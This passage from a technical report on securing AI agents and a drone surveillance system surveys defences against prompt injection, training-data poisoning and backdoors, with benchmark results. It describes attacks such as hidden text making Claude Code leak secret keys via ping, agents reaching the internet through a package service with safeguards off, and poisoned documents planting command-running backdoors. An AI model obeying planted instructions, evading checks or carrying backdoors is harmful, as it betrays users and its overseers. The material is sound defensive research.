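| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3 | 5.4 | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites its text after failures | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 | 7.7 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| AgentDyn, open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 37.8 | 1.7 | 53.3 | 6.7 |

On AgentDojo, Progent lowers task completion by four or five points, far less than the label systems described earlier. The large gap between 11.5% and 1.0% may be due to different models running the agent and writing the rules. In the last row, Progent stops nearly every attack but also prevents nearly all the work, probably for the same reason that CaMeL failed on these tasks.

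### The reproduction with an adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent in June 2026 with an attack aimed at its weakest part, the model that writes its policy rules. The planted text presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, so that this model would add it to the policy. The agent and the rule-writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The team ran the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings three times and reported the means.

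| Setting | Attacks succeed, undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise softened the wording, making the text less suspicious to the rule-writer but also less of a command to the agent. If so, the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office setting doesn't show whether the defence works, because this small model did not follow the planted text there even without one. The average over the other two settings is 38.7% undefended, 6.4% with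 Progent and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

The test used one manually written attack template and no automated search for better wording. Nobody has peer-reviewed it, and the team's company builds security tools on the same principle. With the defence, the system also made about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed roughly two-fifths fewer tasks. However, the result is consistent with Shi and colleagues' adaptive attacks on their own system, which Narisetty and colleagues report succeeded in 0.5% to 4.2% of cases. Neither team tried an attack that uses only calls the policy already allows, and Narisetty and colleagues name that as the next experiment.

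### Fifty transfers of $100

A rule that allows transfers of up to $100 also allows fifty transfers of $100, which total $5,000. A checker that examines one call at a time will allow them all, because each call complies. The analyst needs a second constraint that limits the total, and a checker that keeps a running total across calls.

The rule itself is simple. If *S* is the sum of the transfers approved in the last 24 hours, the checker approves a new transfer of amount *a* only if

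*S + a ≤ L*.

A monitor can enforce this limit because it can always refuse a transfer that would exceed it. The examples below assume a limit *L* of $500.

- If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can move $500 at 23:59 and another $500 two minutes later. A rolling window closes this gap.
- If two calls arrive together when *S* is $400, each may pass the check before either is added to the sum, and the total reaches $600. The checker has to reserve the amount before it forwards the call.
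- If each session or each agent has its own count, an attacker multiplies the limit by opening sessions. The count belongs with the account, ideally at the bank or payment server.
- An attacker who can't steal much can still use up the $500 and block the caterer's payment. A separate allowance for saved payees limits that damage.

*SafeHarness* (2026) uses a simpler mechanism that also limits how long access lasts. At the start of a session, its software issues a token for each tool the agent may use. Each token expires after a set time and permits a fixed number of successful calls. For example, a token that permits three calls to a payment tool with a $100 cap per call allows at most $300 in payments. Because the tokens belong to a session, a limit across sessions still needs a counter elsewhere.

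### Harmless calls that leak in sequence

The calendar agent leaked data through two legitimate tools, and several real leaks have happened the same way. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* describes a case on GitHub in which planted instructions made an agent read files in a private repository and then publish them in a public one. The earlier rule against sending anything after a file read would stop this, but it would be too broad here, as it was for the calendar agent.

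Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, make the rule more selective by keeping a label on every file. In their example, the agent may read a confidential inventory and may upload status reports to an outside site. It then runs three commands:

1. Upload the report. The report carries the label "public", so the upload goes through.
2. Copy the inventory over the report. The copy goes through, and the report now takes the label "sensitive".
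3. Upload the report. The software refuses.

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule based only on the text of a single command could allow one and refuse the other. The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate copies.

Several agents can also leak data by acting in sequence. Suppose one agent can read personnel files but cannot send anything outside, and another can email customers but cannot read the files. If they can message each other, they can leak the files together, though neither could alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at design time by analysing how an organisation has spread its permissions over agents and departments. The analysis identifies combinations that deserve a check or an approval step, which other software then has to supply.

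### The objection that nobody can write the policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing rules outside it. It also describes the main difficulty with this approach.

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can pick the permissions it needs from a list, and the user can see them. An agent's purpose depends on the task, which the user states in ordinary language, often incompletely, and the agent finds out the rest as it goes. The right policy therefore differs from task to task and changes during the task. No person can write policies at that rate, so a language model is the obvious choice to write them, but this makes a trusted component unpredictable. An engineer can verify a conventional checker against a specification, but nobody has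 a specification of which actions each request should permit. Comparing the request with the finished policy doesn't solve this, because the request is ambiguous and any automatic comparison will sometimes be wrong.

The objection is sound, but it applies only to the claim that the policy allows no more than the task needs. When a model writes the policy, that claim can at best be measured. Progent's results are such measurements and, as expected, they vary with the model and the task. The other claim, that every call complies with the policy, remains an enforced constraint whoever wrote the policy.

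**Narrow agents.** *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* argues for agents with a single job, such as rescheduling meetings, because people can state what such an agent must never do. A person can then write the policy once and test it. The drone system's agent is already close to this, since it turns requests into missions and reports back. This approach offers little to anyone who needs a general office assistant.

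The model can propose any policy change if software accepts only changes that narrow the permitted actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an advantage of explicit rules, because narrowing keeps every earlier exclusion in place. However, open-ended tasks commonly turn out to need new permissions, which they cannot gain under this scheme.

Progent also lets an organisation write a fixed policy that the model can't change and that takes priority over the task's policy. The fixed policy should forbid dangerous calls explicitly, because Progent passes any call that the policy doesn't mention to the model-written rules, which may allow it.

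**Enforcement at the operating-system boundary.** Rules about tool names fail when one tool, such as a coding agent's command line, can do almost anything. Even a harmless-looking command can have other effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code in which text hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then run "ping", a command that tests a network connection. The developers required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but had allowed ping without it. Looking up the address to ping sent the keys to the attacker's server.

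The same gap can exist without an attacker. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running evaluations with some safeguards switched off. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the open internet.

Two systems from 2026 place the check below the tools, where every program has to ask for files and connections.

### Tether

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its outgoing network traffic in a proxy. It translates the recorded requests into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. Because Tether checks actions rather than script names, it detects when a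 script sends data over the network even if the script's name suggests otherwise.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding and system-administration work from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attack runs in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Auto Mode, the model-based judge in Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. Giving that judge Tether's policy as text reduced wrong blocks to 3.5% but also lowered the share of attacks it caught to 89.2%.

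Many runs are out of scope. By the team's count, 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require understanding the content, for instance to notice malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Runs that use databases or background programs are also out of scope, although Tether can block such operations entirely. The team refined its policy by trying successive versions on benchmark runs, so the measured rate of wrong blocks is probably too low for new work. In a separate test on ten tasks, an agent told to get past Tether succeeded 40% of the time at first and never after two rounds of repairs. One early gap was that Tether did not track a second name for the same file.

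Tether's approach to writing policies partly answers the objection. The team used the same 24 rules for every task and changed only the labels and lists of permitted places, which they took from each task's description. They also used a proof checker to prove seven properties of the rules, including that secret data never leaves the machine. The proofs don't cover the translation from system requests into actions, where the team found its bugs.

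### Kairos

Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' system, puts the agent in a small virtual machine and checks everything that leaves it. A checker that can only allow or refuse has to decide too early. In their example, an online guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the user saves a version of some code. Legitimate guides do this too, and the difference appears only when the hook runs and tries to send away a private key.

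Kairos therefore has a third option, which is to hold the action while the agent continues on a private copy of the files as if the installation had happened. If the hook then misbehaves, the software discards the copy, and nothing outside it has changed. The edit automata described earlier use the same technique and have the same limit when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

A written policy decides the clear cases by checking whether values such as a recipient came from a trusted source. A person or a second language model judges the remaining cases but cannot overturn the policy's refusals.

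| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeed | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Kairos with a model as judge | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos refusing every unclear case | About the same as with the judge | 42.7% |

On this benchmark, the judge thus restored half of the work with no measurable loss of security. When the attacker rewrote its text after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defense. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. Because AgentDojo's tools are simulated, an adapter passed their calls to the checker, so the security figures reflect Kairos's decisions but not its virtual machine.

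Checking at the lower boundary also has a drawback, because a checker there has only a network request and its contents, whereas one at the tool can apply a rule to the field "recipient". Hempel and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and an agent with a command line probably needs both.

### Asking a person

Most of these systems ask a person to decide cases that rules can't settle, but every approval step also gives the attacker someone to persuade. How well this works depends on how often the person is asked and what they see.

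When attacks are rare, a checker that asks a person for approval will ask mostly about harmless runs. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains an attack and the checker wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless runs, Tether's overall figure. The person would receive about 48 questions, 47 of them about harmless runs. Someone who has correctly approved the last 40 has good reason to approve the next. If the checker asked about every call, with ten calls to a run, the attack would be one question in 10,000.

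This tendency to approve by habit is widely known as approval fatigue. The evidence for it in agents is indirect. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* cites earlier security research on habituation and did not test users, and Shi and colleagues simulated their users. They found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which is encouraging, but they used AgentDojo, where few tasks change course. Open-ended work would produce more approval requests.

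What a person sees when asked to approve a policy update also matters. In Progent's example, the policy has to expand to allow Slack messages before the agent has looked up the user's account name, so a person who approves the update permits messages to anyone until the next update narrows the rule. The request looks reasonable, and the person probably won't notice how broad it is. It is safer to ask for approval of one exact tool call.

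For a payment, the console should show the payee and amount that the checker reads from the call itself. It should leave out the agent's own explanation, because an attacker who controls the agent also writes the explanation. The approval should expire with that call, so the agent can't change the payee or pay twice.

Confirmation also takes time. A user who is about to pay a new supplier can telephone the supplier first. In the earlier calculation, the alert has ten seconds to reach the drone operator, who may also be dealing with a flood of false alerts that the intruder caused. It is then safer for the drone to refuse by default and stay on its route than to ask the operator.

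### Attacks inside the task's own permissions

Shi and colleagues treat attacks that use only the tool calls a task requires as out of scope for Progent. For example, if a user asks an agent to choose and buy a printer, a planted review can steer it towards the attacker's printer, and the task requires a purchase call anyway. They also exclude attacks on the agent's text, such as a false summary, because no tool call carries them out.

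The other systems have the same gap in different places. The adaptive attacks that succeeded against Kairos targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, as in "do what this email asks". Tether can't block malicious code in a file that the agent has permission to edit. The table grades the constraints as before and also lists what an attacker can still do while each one holds.

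| Constraint | Status | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls only the tools, with only the arguments, that the policy allows | Enforced | Misuse an allowed call |
| The policy allows only what the task needs | Measured, if a model writes it | Use whatever it allows in excess |
| Transfers total at most $500 in any 24 hours | Enforced, if the payment server keeps the count | Take $500 |
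| No file labelled sensitive leaves the machine | Enforced for the actions that the software traces | Leak a file that nobody labelled |
| A person approves every new payee | Enforced | Deceive the person |
| The person approves only genuine payees | Aspiration | – |

Each extra permission allows some attacks that would otherwise be refused, so the easiest improvement is often to redesign the task so that the agent needs fewer permissions. If the user picks three printers and the agent only compares them, a planted review can still mislead the comparison, but it can't add a new seller. The drone system has less room for such redesign because its agent must be able to send a drone to look at something unexpected, and the decoy attack needs no other permission. Once the drone has set off, the outcome depends on the 90-second limit on how long ground can go unwatched.

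## Controls on training data, retraining and model updates

An attacker can also change the learned controller itself. Suppose someone adds a few hundred images to the training set of the drones' vision model, each showing a person with a yellow square on the chest but labelled "no person". The trained model detects people normally but may miss anyone who wears the square. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. Poisoning the training data creates a new error in the model, whereas an attacker using an adversarial patch has to find an error the model already makes.

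Answering the handbook's question of whether an adversary could have planted a flaw in the control algorithm requires examining the control structure for development. The controllers in that structure are the people and programs that collect data, start training and approve releases. The derivations below are illustrative.

| How the attacker changes the controller | Constraint | Responsible part | What it leaves open |
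|---|---|---|---|
| Adds images to the data store | Only named people may write to the store, and training uses only files on a signed list | Data store and training server | Bad images that a reviewer signed |
| Replaces a pretrained component on a download site | Training stops unless the component matches the fingerprint on record | Training server | A backdoor that was there before anyone recorded the fingerprint |
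| Installs altered weights on a drone | A drone loads only weights that the release gate has signed | The drone's start-up software | A backdoor acquired before signing |
| Steers a model that learns in operation | Weights are read-only in service | The drone's software | Anything else that persists, such as an agent's notes |

Software can enforce all four constraints because each concerns a write or a load that it can refuse, but none limits the behavior that the signed weights produce.

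### Signing, release and rollback

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. A signed pipeline uses fingerprints as follows:

1. A reviewer approves a batch of images. Software lists each image's fingerprint, supplier and date, and the reviewer signs the list.
2. The training server recomputes each fingerprint as it loads the file. If it checked only at approval, an attacker could swap the file afterwards. A list of web addresses won't do, because whoever owns an address can change what it serves.
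3. The server records the fingerprints of the data list, the pretrained component, the training code and the finished weights.
4. Two people check this record and the test results, and a separate machine signs the weights. If the training server held the signing key, anyone who took over the server could sign anything.
5. Each drone checks the signature before it loads the weights.

The team can also use the record to decide how far to roll back. Suppose it released models in February, April and June, and learns in July that a supplier it added in March was hostile. The February model is the last clean release, because the April model and every model fine-tuned from it are suspect. An attacker can also exploit rollback, since old versions have known flaws, so a drone should accept an old model only if it is on a current signed list.

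If another company hosts the agent's language model, the drone team doesn't have the weights and so can't fingerprint them. The team can ask for a fixed version and send the same test prompts every day to look for changes, so it can at best measure whether the constraint holds.

### How many poisoned documents an attack takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested whether poisoned documents have less effect in a larger training set. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

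Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In smaller experiments with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data. The same held for fine-tuning an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

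These are simple behaviours, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would suffice for a more complex one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Even so, the finding undermines any constraint that caps untrusted data as a percentage of training data. The table assumes that at most 0.01% of training tokens may come from unreviewed sources, and it uses the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

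| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents the 0.01% rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 700 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 2,400 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 8,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 15,500 |

The rule allows the attacker 22 times as many documents in the last row as in the first, though it seems equally strict in every row. The analyst should write a count instead, such as "no more than 50 unreviewed documents in total". A limit per source is weaker, because an attacker can pose as many different sources. The number of documents that remain also matters for filters. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter has to remove 97.5% of them to get down to 250.

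A count is realistic for the drones' vision model, whose images come from known suppliers, but not for a language model trained on the public web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe an easy way to poison such a model's training data by posting in the public discussion areas of other people's websites. They also built a method for estimating how much of this text survives crawling and filtering.

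### Backdoors that survive clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training on clean data removes the effects of poisoned web text from agents. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through three further stages of training on clean data.

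The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. In the more dangerous version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so the user's own request might trigger it. Most of the poisoned data that worked was ordinary prose, such as a note stating that a certain path calls for that command.

| Model | Prompts with the path trigger on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries |
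|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. A release gate that tests only normal performance would therefore pass them.

This doesn't confirm that a near-constant number of poisoned documents works for agents, because the corpus size never varied. Judging by its token count, the 0.1% dose is also about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test that dose with the path trigger.

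Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check the agent's actions before they happen. A tool policy that forbids running code from unlisted addresses blocks such a command whether a planted email or a planted training document caused it. But it doesn't stop a backdoored coding agent from writing subtly flawed code, a problem Hu and colleagues describe as open.

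### Looking for backdoors in finished weights

An analyst would most like to require that the weights contain no hidden behaviour. Several groups have built scanners that search for it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%.

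The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely and relies on memorised poison appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts related to it. This suggests that free generation works poorly when the trigger is a style of talking rather than a fixed phrase.

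*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. On two small language models, the method's top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed against backdoors that Khilar trained to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

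A clean scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor if the trainer is untrusted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can hide a check for a digital signature inside a classifier. An input with a valid signature gets whatever output the attacker wants, and without the attacker's key nobody can feasibly find such an input by testing. For one family of simpler learners, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker controls the training process in these constructions, so the result doesn't mean that every backdoor from poisoned data is undetectable.

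A release gate should still run a scanner, since it catches careless attackers. Compliance with the resulting constraint is measured only for the kinds of backdoor in the scanner's tests, so ruling out all hidden behaviour remains an aspiration.

### Partition and vote

A defence can also guarantee that a limited amount of poison does not change a decision, without finding the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this with many models and a vote:

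1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* groups, using only the example's own content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one group.
2. Software trains one model on each group, separately and in a repeatable way.
3. All *k* models classify each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The proof assumes the worst, namely that one bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on its group. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n₁* votes and the runner-up *n₂*, the answer survives any

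*r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋*

additions or removals, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 vision models look at a figure by the fence, and 38 vote "person", 10 vote "animal" and 2 vote "vehicle". Corrupting 14 models could tie "person" and "animal" at 24 votes each. The answer therefore stays "person" with up to 14 corrupted models if ties go to "person", or 13 if ties go to "animal". An attacker who only adds images needs at least 15 of them in the first case and 14 in the second. Altering an existing image counts as a removal and an addition, and can corrupt two models, so eight or seven altered images, respectively, might be enough.

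The calculation also works if the data were already poisoned when the models voted. If no more than *r* changes separate the poisoned data from the clean data, a gap of 28 votes means that the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

For UCA-05, the missing alert, a lower threshold works better than a majority vote. If the system raises an alert whenever at least 10 of the 50 models vote "person", an attacker in this example has to corrupt 29 models to suppress the alert. The lower threshold also makes false alerts easier to cause.

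The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to keep their correct answers.

| Task | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
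| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Adding models raises the maximum guarantee, *k*/2, but leaves each model less training data. Beyond some point, the models' votes become more divided and the guarantee shrinks. The method therefore suits easy classification tasks with many examples per class.

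Running the models is a bigger obstacle than training them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks for the smaller groups. With 16 models, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. That is too slow for most small drones, though a computer on the ground could run the vote.

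Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to text and tool calls. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each group. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent issue a different valid call. The agent picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3, and returning to 0.3 seconds requires running the models in parallel.

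The voting guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote. Extending the guarantee to the pretraining data would mean training hundreds of language models, each on a small part of the text.

### Learning in operation and stored memory

Some teams retrain a vision model on footage from its own cameras. If the current model also labels that footage, each intruder it misses becomes a training image labelled "no person", and the next model learns the same mistake. An attacker could then poison the training data by walking past the cameras every evening wearing an adversarial patch. Freezing the weights in service prevents immediate changes to the model. To prevent slower changes through retraining, a further rule can require that a person or the thermal sensor, not the model itself, label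 the training data.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights stay frozen, because many agents keep notes between tasks. The red team's list in the exercise by Walsh and colleagues includes poisoning the agent's memory with false positives. An illustrative version goes as follows:

1. For ten nights, someone sends a dog along the north fence. The drone raises an alert each time, and the operator correctly marks it as false.
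2. The agent stores a note that alerts at the north fence are usually animals.
3. On the eleventh night, a person crawls along the fence. The agent reads the detection next to its own note and raises no alert.

Everything in memory is accurate, and it came from the operator, so checks on origin find nothing wrong. The notes have nevertheless changed the rule that turns detections into alerts, which is what retraining would do. They need similar controls:

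- A note may raise the priority of an alert but never cancel or delay one. The tool server sends the alert without consulting the notes.
- A note that lowers priority needs the operator's approval and expires after 24 hours.
- Software saves a dated copy of the memory every day. When the team rolls back a model, it also restores the memory from before the attack.

The ban on cancelling alerts can be enforced because it sits outside the agent. Having the notes give a fair picture of the fence is still only a goal. The operator also remembers the ten dogs and may look less carefully at the next alert. Restoring a saved copy of the agent would not undo that, but unannounced drills with a real person at the fence would show how often it happens.

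### Approving a range of updates in advance

A team that retrains every month can't repeat the full hazard analysis each time, but it can't skip the analysis either. Medical regulators face the same problem. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer has to submit a significant change to an authorised device for a new review. Under a plan, the FDA reviews the intended changes together with the device, and a change that follows the plan needs no new submission. The plan has three parts:

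- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for managing the data, retraining, testing against set acceptance criteria and rolling out the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks

An illustrative plan for the drones might let the team retrain the same network on new images from the signed store, with the same categories. The new model would have to miss no more people than the old one by day, at night and in rain, counted separately, on test images that the training team never sees. The team would run it on one drone for a week before installing it on the rest. The plan would not cover a new pretrained component or a new "friendly vehicle" category that silences alerts.

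The FDA's model concerns safety and effectiveness. A poisoner can work entirely within such a plan because it allows new images, so the plan has to include the data controls above. The plan also limits how much a bad update can change, because the update can't add a new command or a new reason to stay silent.

A change makes some part of the hazard analysis out of date, whether or not a plan covers it. The triggers below are a working convention.

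| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights within the plan | Tests and proofs about the network |
| A new data supplier, pretrained component or hosted model version | Loss scenarios for development, then the tests |
| A new sensor, input format or kind of stored note | Loss scenarios for operation |
| A new tool, command or category that affects alerts | Unsafe control actions, and everything after them |
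| Faster drones or a later alert | The numbers in the limits, such as the 90 seconds |
| A new site or purpose | The whole analysis, from the losses onwards |
| An incident, a failed drill or a newly published attack | Every scenario that relied on the broken assumption |

The last trigger does not require a model update. Souly and colleagues' result changed no model in service, but any team that had relied on a percentage limit needed to reopen a scenario when the result appeared.

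## Constraints placed on the network itself

With signed data and frozen weights, the drone team knows which vision model is flying, but not how it will respond to a patch on an intruder's jacket. Two requirements on the team's list concern the network's own behaviour: "the vision model shall not be fooled by patches" and "the agent shall ignore instructions in retrieved text". No mechanism enforces either requirement. The team can prove some narrower statements about the vision model, but it can only measure how the agent behaves.

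### What a robustness proof covers

The usual provable statement is local robustness. Take one image *x* and a radius *ε*. The network *f* is robust at *x* if

*f(x′) = f(x)* for every *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all *i*,

where *i* runs over the image's brightness values, three per pixel. Engineers usually write the radius as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps. At 8/255, an attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps, which people hardly notice.

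Proving robustness for 1,000 stored images of people gives 1,000 separate guarantees, none of which is about the new frames a drone will record in flight. Each guarantee also shows only that the network's output is stable within the radius, not that it is correct, so a network that misses a person throughout the radius is still robust there.

### Bound propagation

To prove robustness, software pushes the whole set of permitted images through the network at once and works out the range of possible outputs. Suppose a toy detector has two inputs and reports a person when its score is positive:

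- *x₁* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x₂* between 0.2 and 0.4
- *h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)* and *h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)*
- *score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3*

The simplest method tracks a range for each neuron. Here *h₁* lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and *h₂* between 0 and 0.4, so the score lies between −0.1 and 0.7. This range includes negative scores, so the method can't rule them out. But the −0.1 combines the lowest *h₁*, which requires *x₁* = 0.4, with the highest *h₂*, which requires *x₁* = 0.6, so no input can produce it.

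Better tools track each neuron's value as a formula instead of only a range. Both neurons stay at or above zero for every permitted input, so the score is (*x₁ + x₂*) − (*x₁ − x₂*) − 0.3 = 2*x₂* − 0.3. This lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the detector provably reports a person.

In a real network, some neurons may be on or off depending on the input. The software then encloses the output of each such neuron between two straight lines, which widens the computed range. If the final range still includes a wrong answer, the software splits the problem into a case with one of these neurons on and a case with it off. Twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases. The search therefore ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. An analyst should record a timeout as "not proved".

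### What the tools managed in 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP competition compares these tools on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the whole track and on seven of its benchmarks.

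| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft on a collision course (five inputs) | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a small quadrotor controller | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Object detection with a shrunken YOLO network | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Recognising objects while the camera moves slightly | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 |
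| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 |

Verification has become much faster on the aircraft benchmark. When researchers first verified those networks, checking some properties took days, and some checks never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 properties, with less than two minutes allowed for each.

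The detection benchmark is the closest to the drones' vision model. It requires that at least one predicted box still match the same object after any permitted change to the image. The tools did well on it, but the images were 52 by 52 pixels and the network was much smaller than the original. The traffic-sign networks classified up to 96% of ordinary German signs correctly, but no tool proved any robustness property for them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to most of the properties.

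The overall success rate of 94% is a poor predictor of success on an arbitrary network, because the teams that propose benchmarks choose problems that current tools have some chance of solving within a time limit. Several teams also filter out the easy ones.

The proofs also depend on the tools being right. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most properties with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere. An analyst who relies on a proof should get it from two unrelated tools. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is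 to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

A proof about the network may also fail to hold on the hardware that runs it. Many verification tools model arithmetic as exact, but hardware rounds. If the team compresses the weights to fit a drone's processor, the drone runs a different network from the one in the proof.

### Training a network to be provable

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by attacking it while it learns. It looks for the weights *w* that minimise the average, over the training images, of

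*max loss(w, x + δ, y)*, taken over all changes *δ* within the radius,

where *y* is the correct label. In practice, the software can only search for the worst *δ* by taking small steps that increase the loss. The network learns to resist the attacks this search finds, and a better search may find others. Certified training adds the ranges from bound propagation to the loss, so the resulting network is also easier to prove things about.

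Both kinds of training reduce accuracy. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses classifiers that its proposer trained with the best current methods. At a radius of two brightness steps, one of them classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly and was provably correct throughout the radius for 66.0%. At eight steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A vision model that is wrong about more than two in five ordinary photographs would be useless on a perimeter. A printed pattern also changes brightness by far more than eight steps.

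### Randomized smoothing

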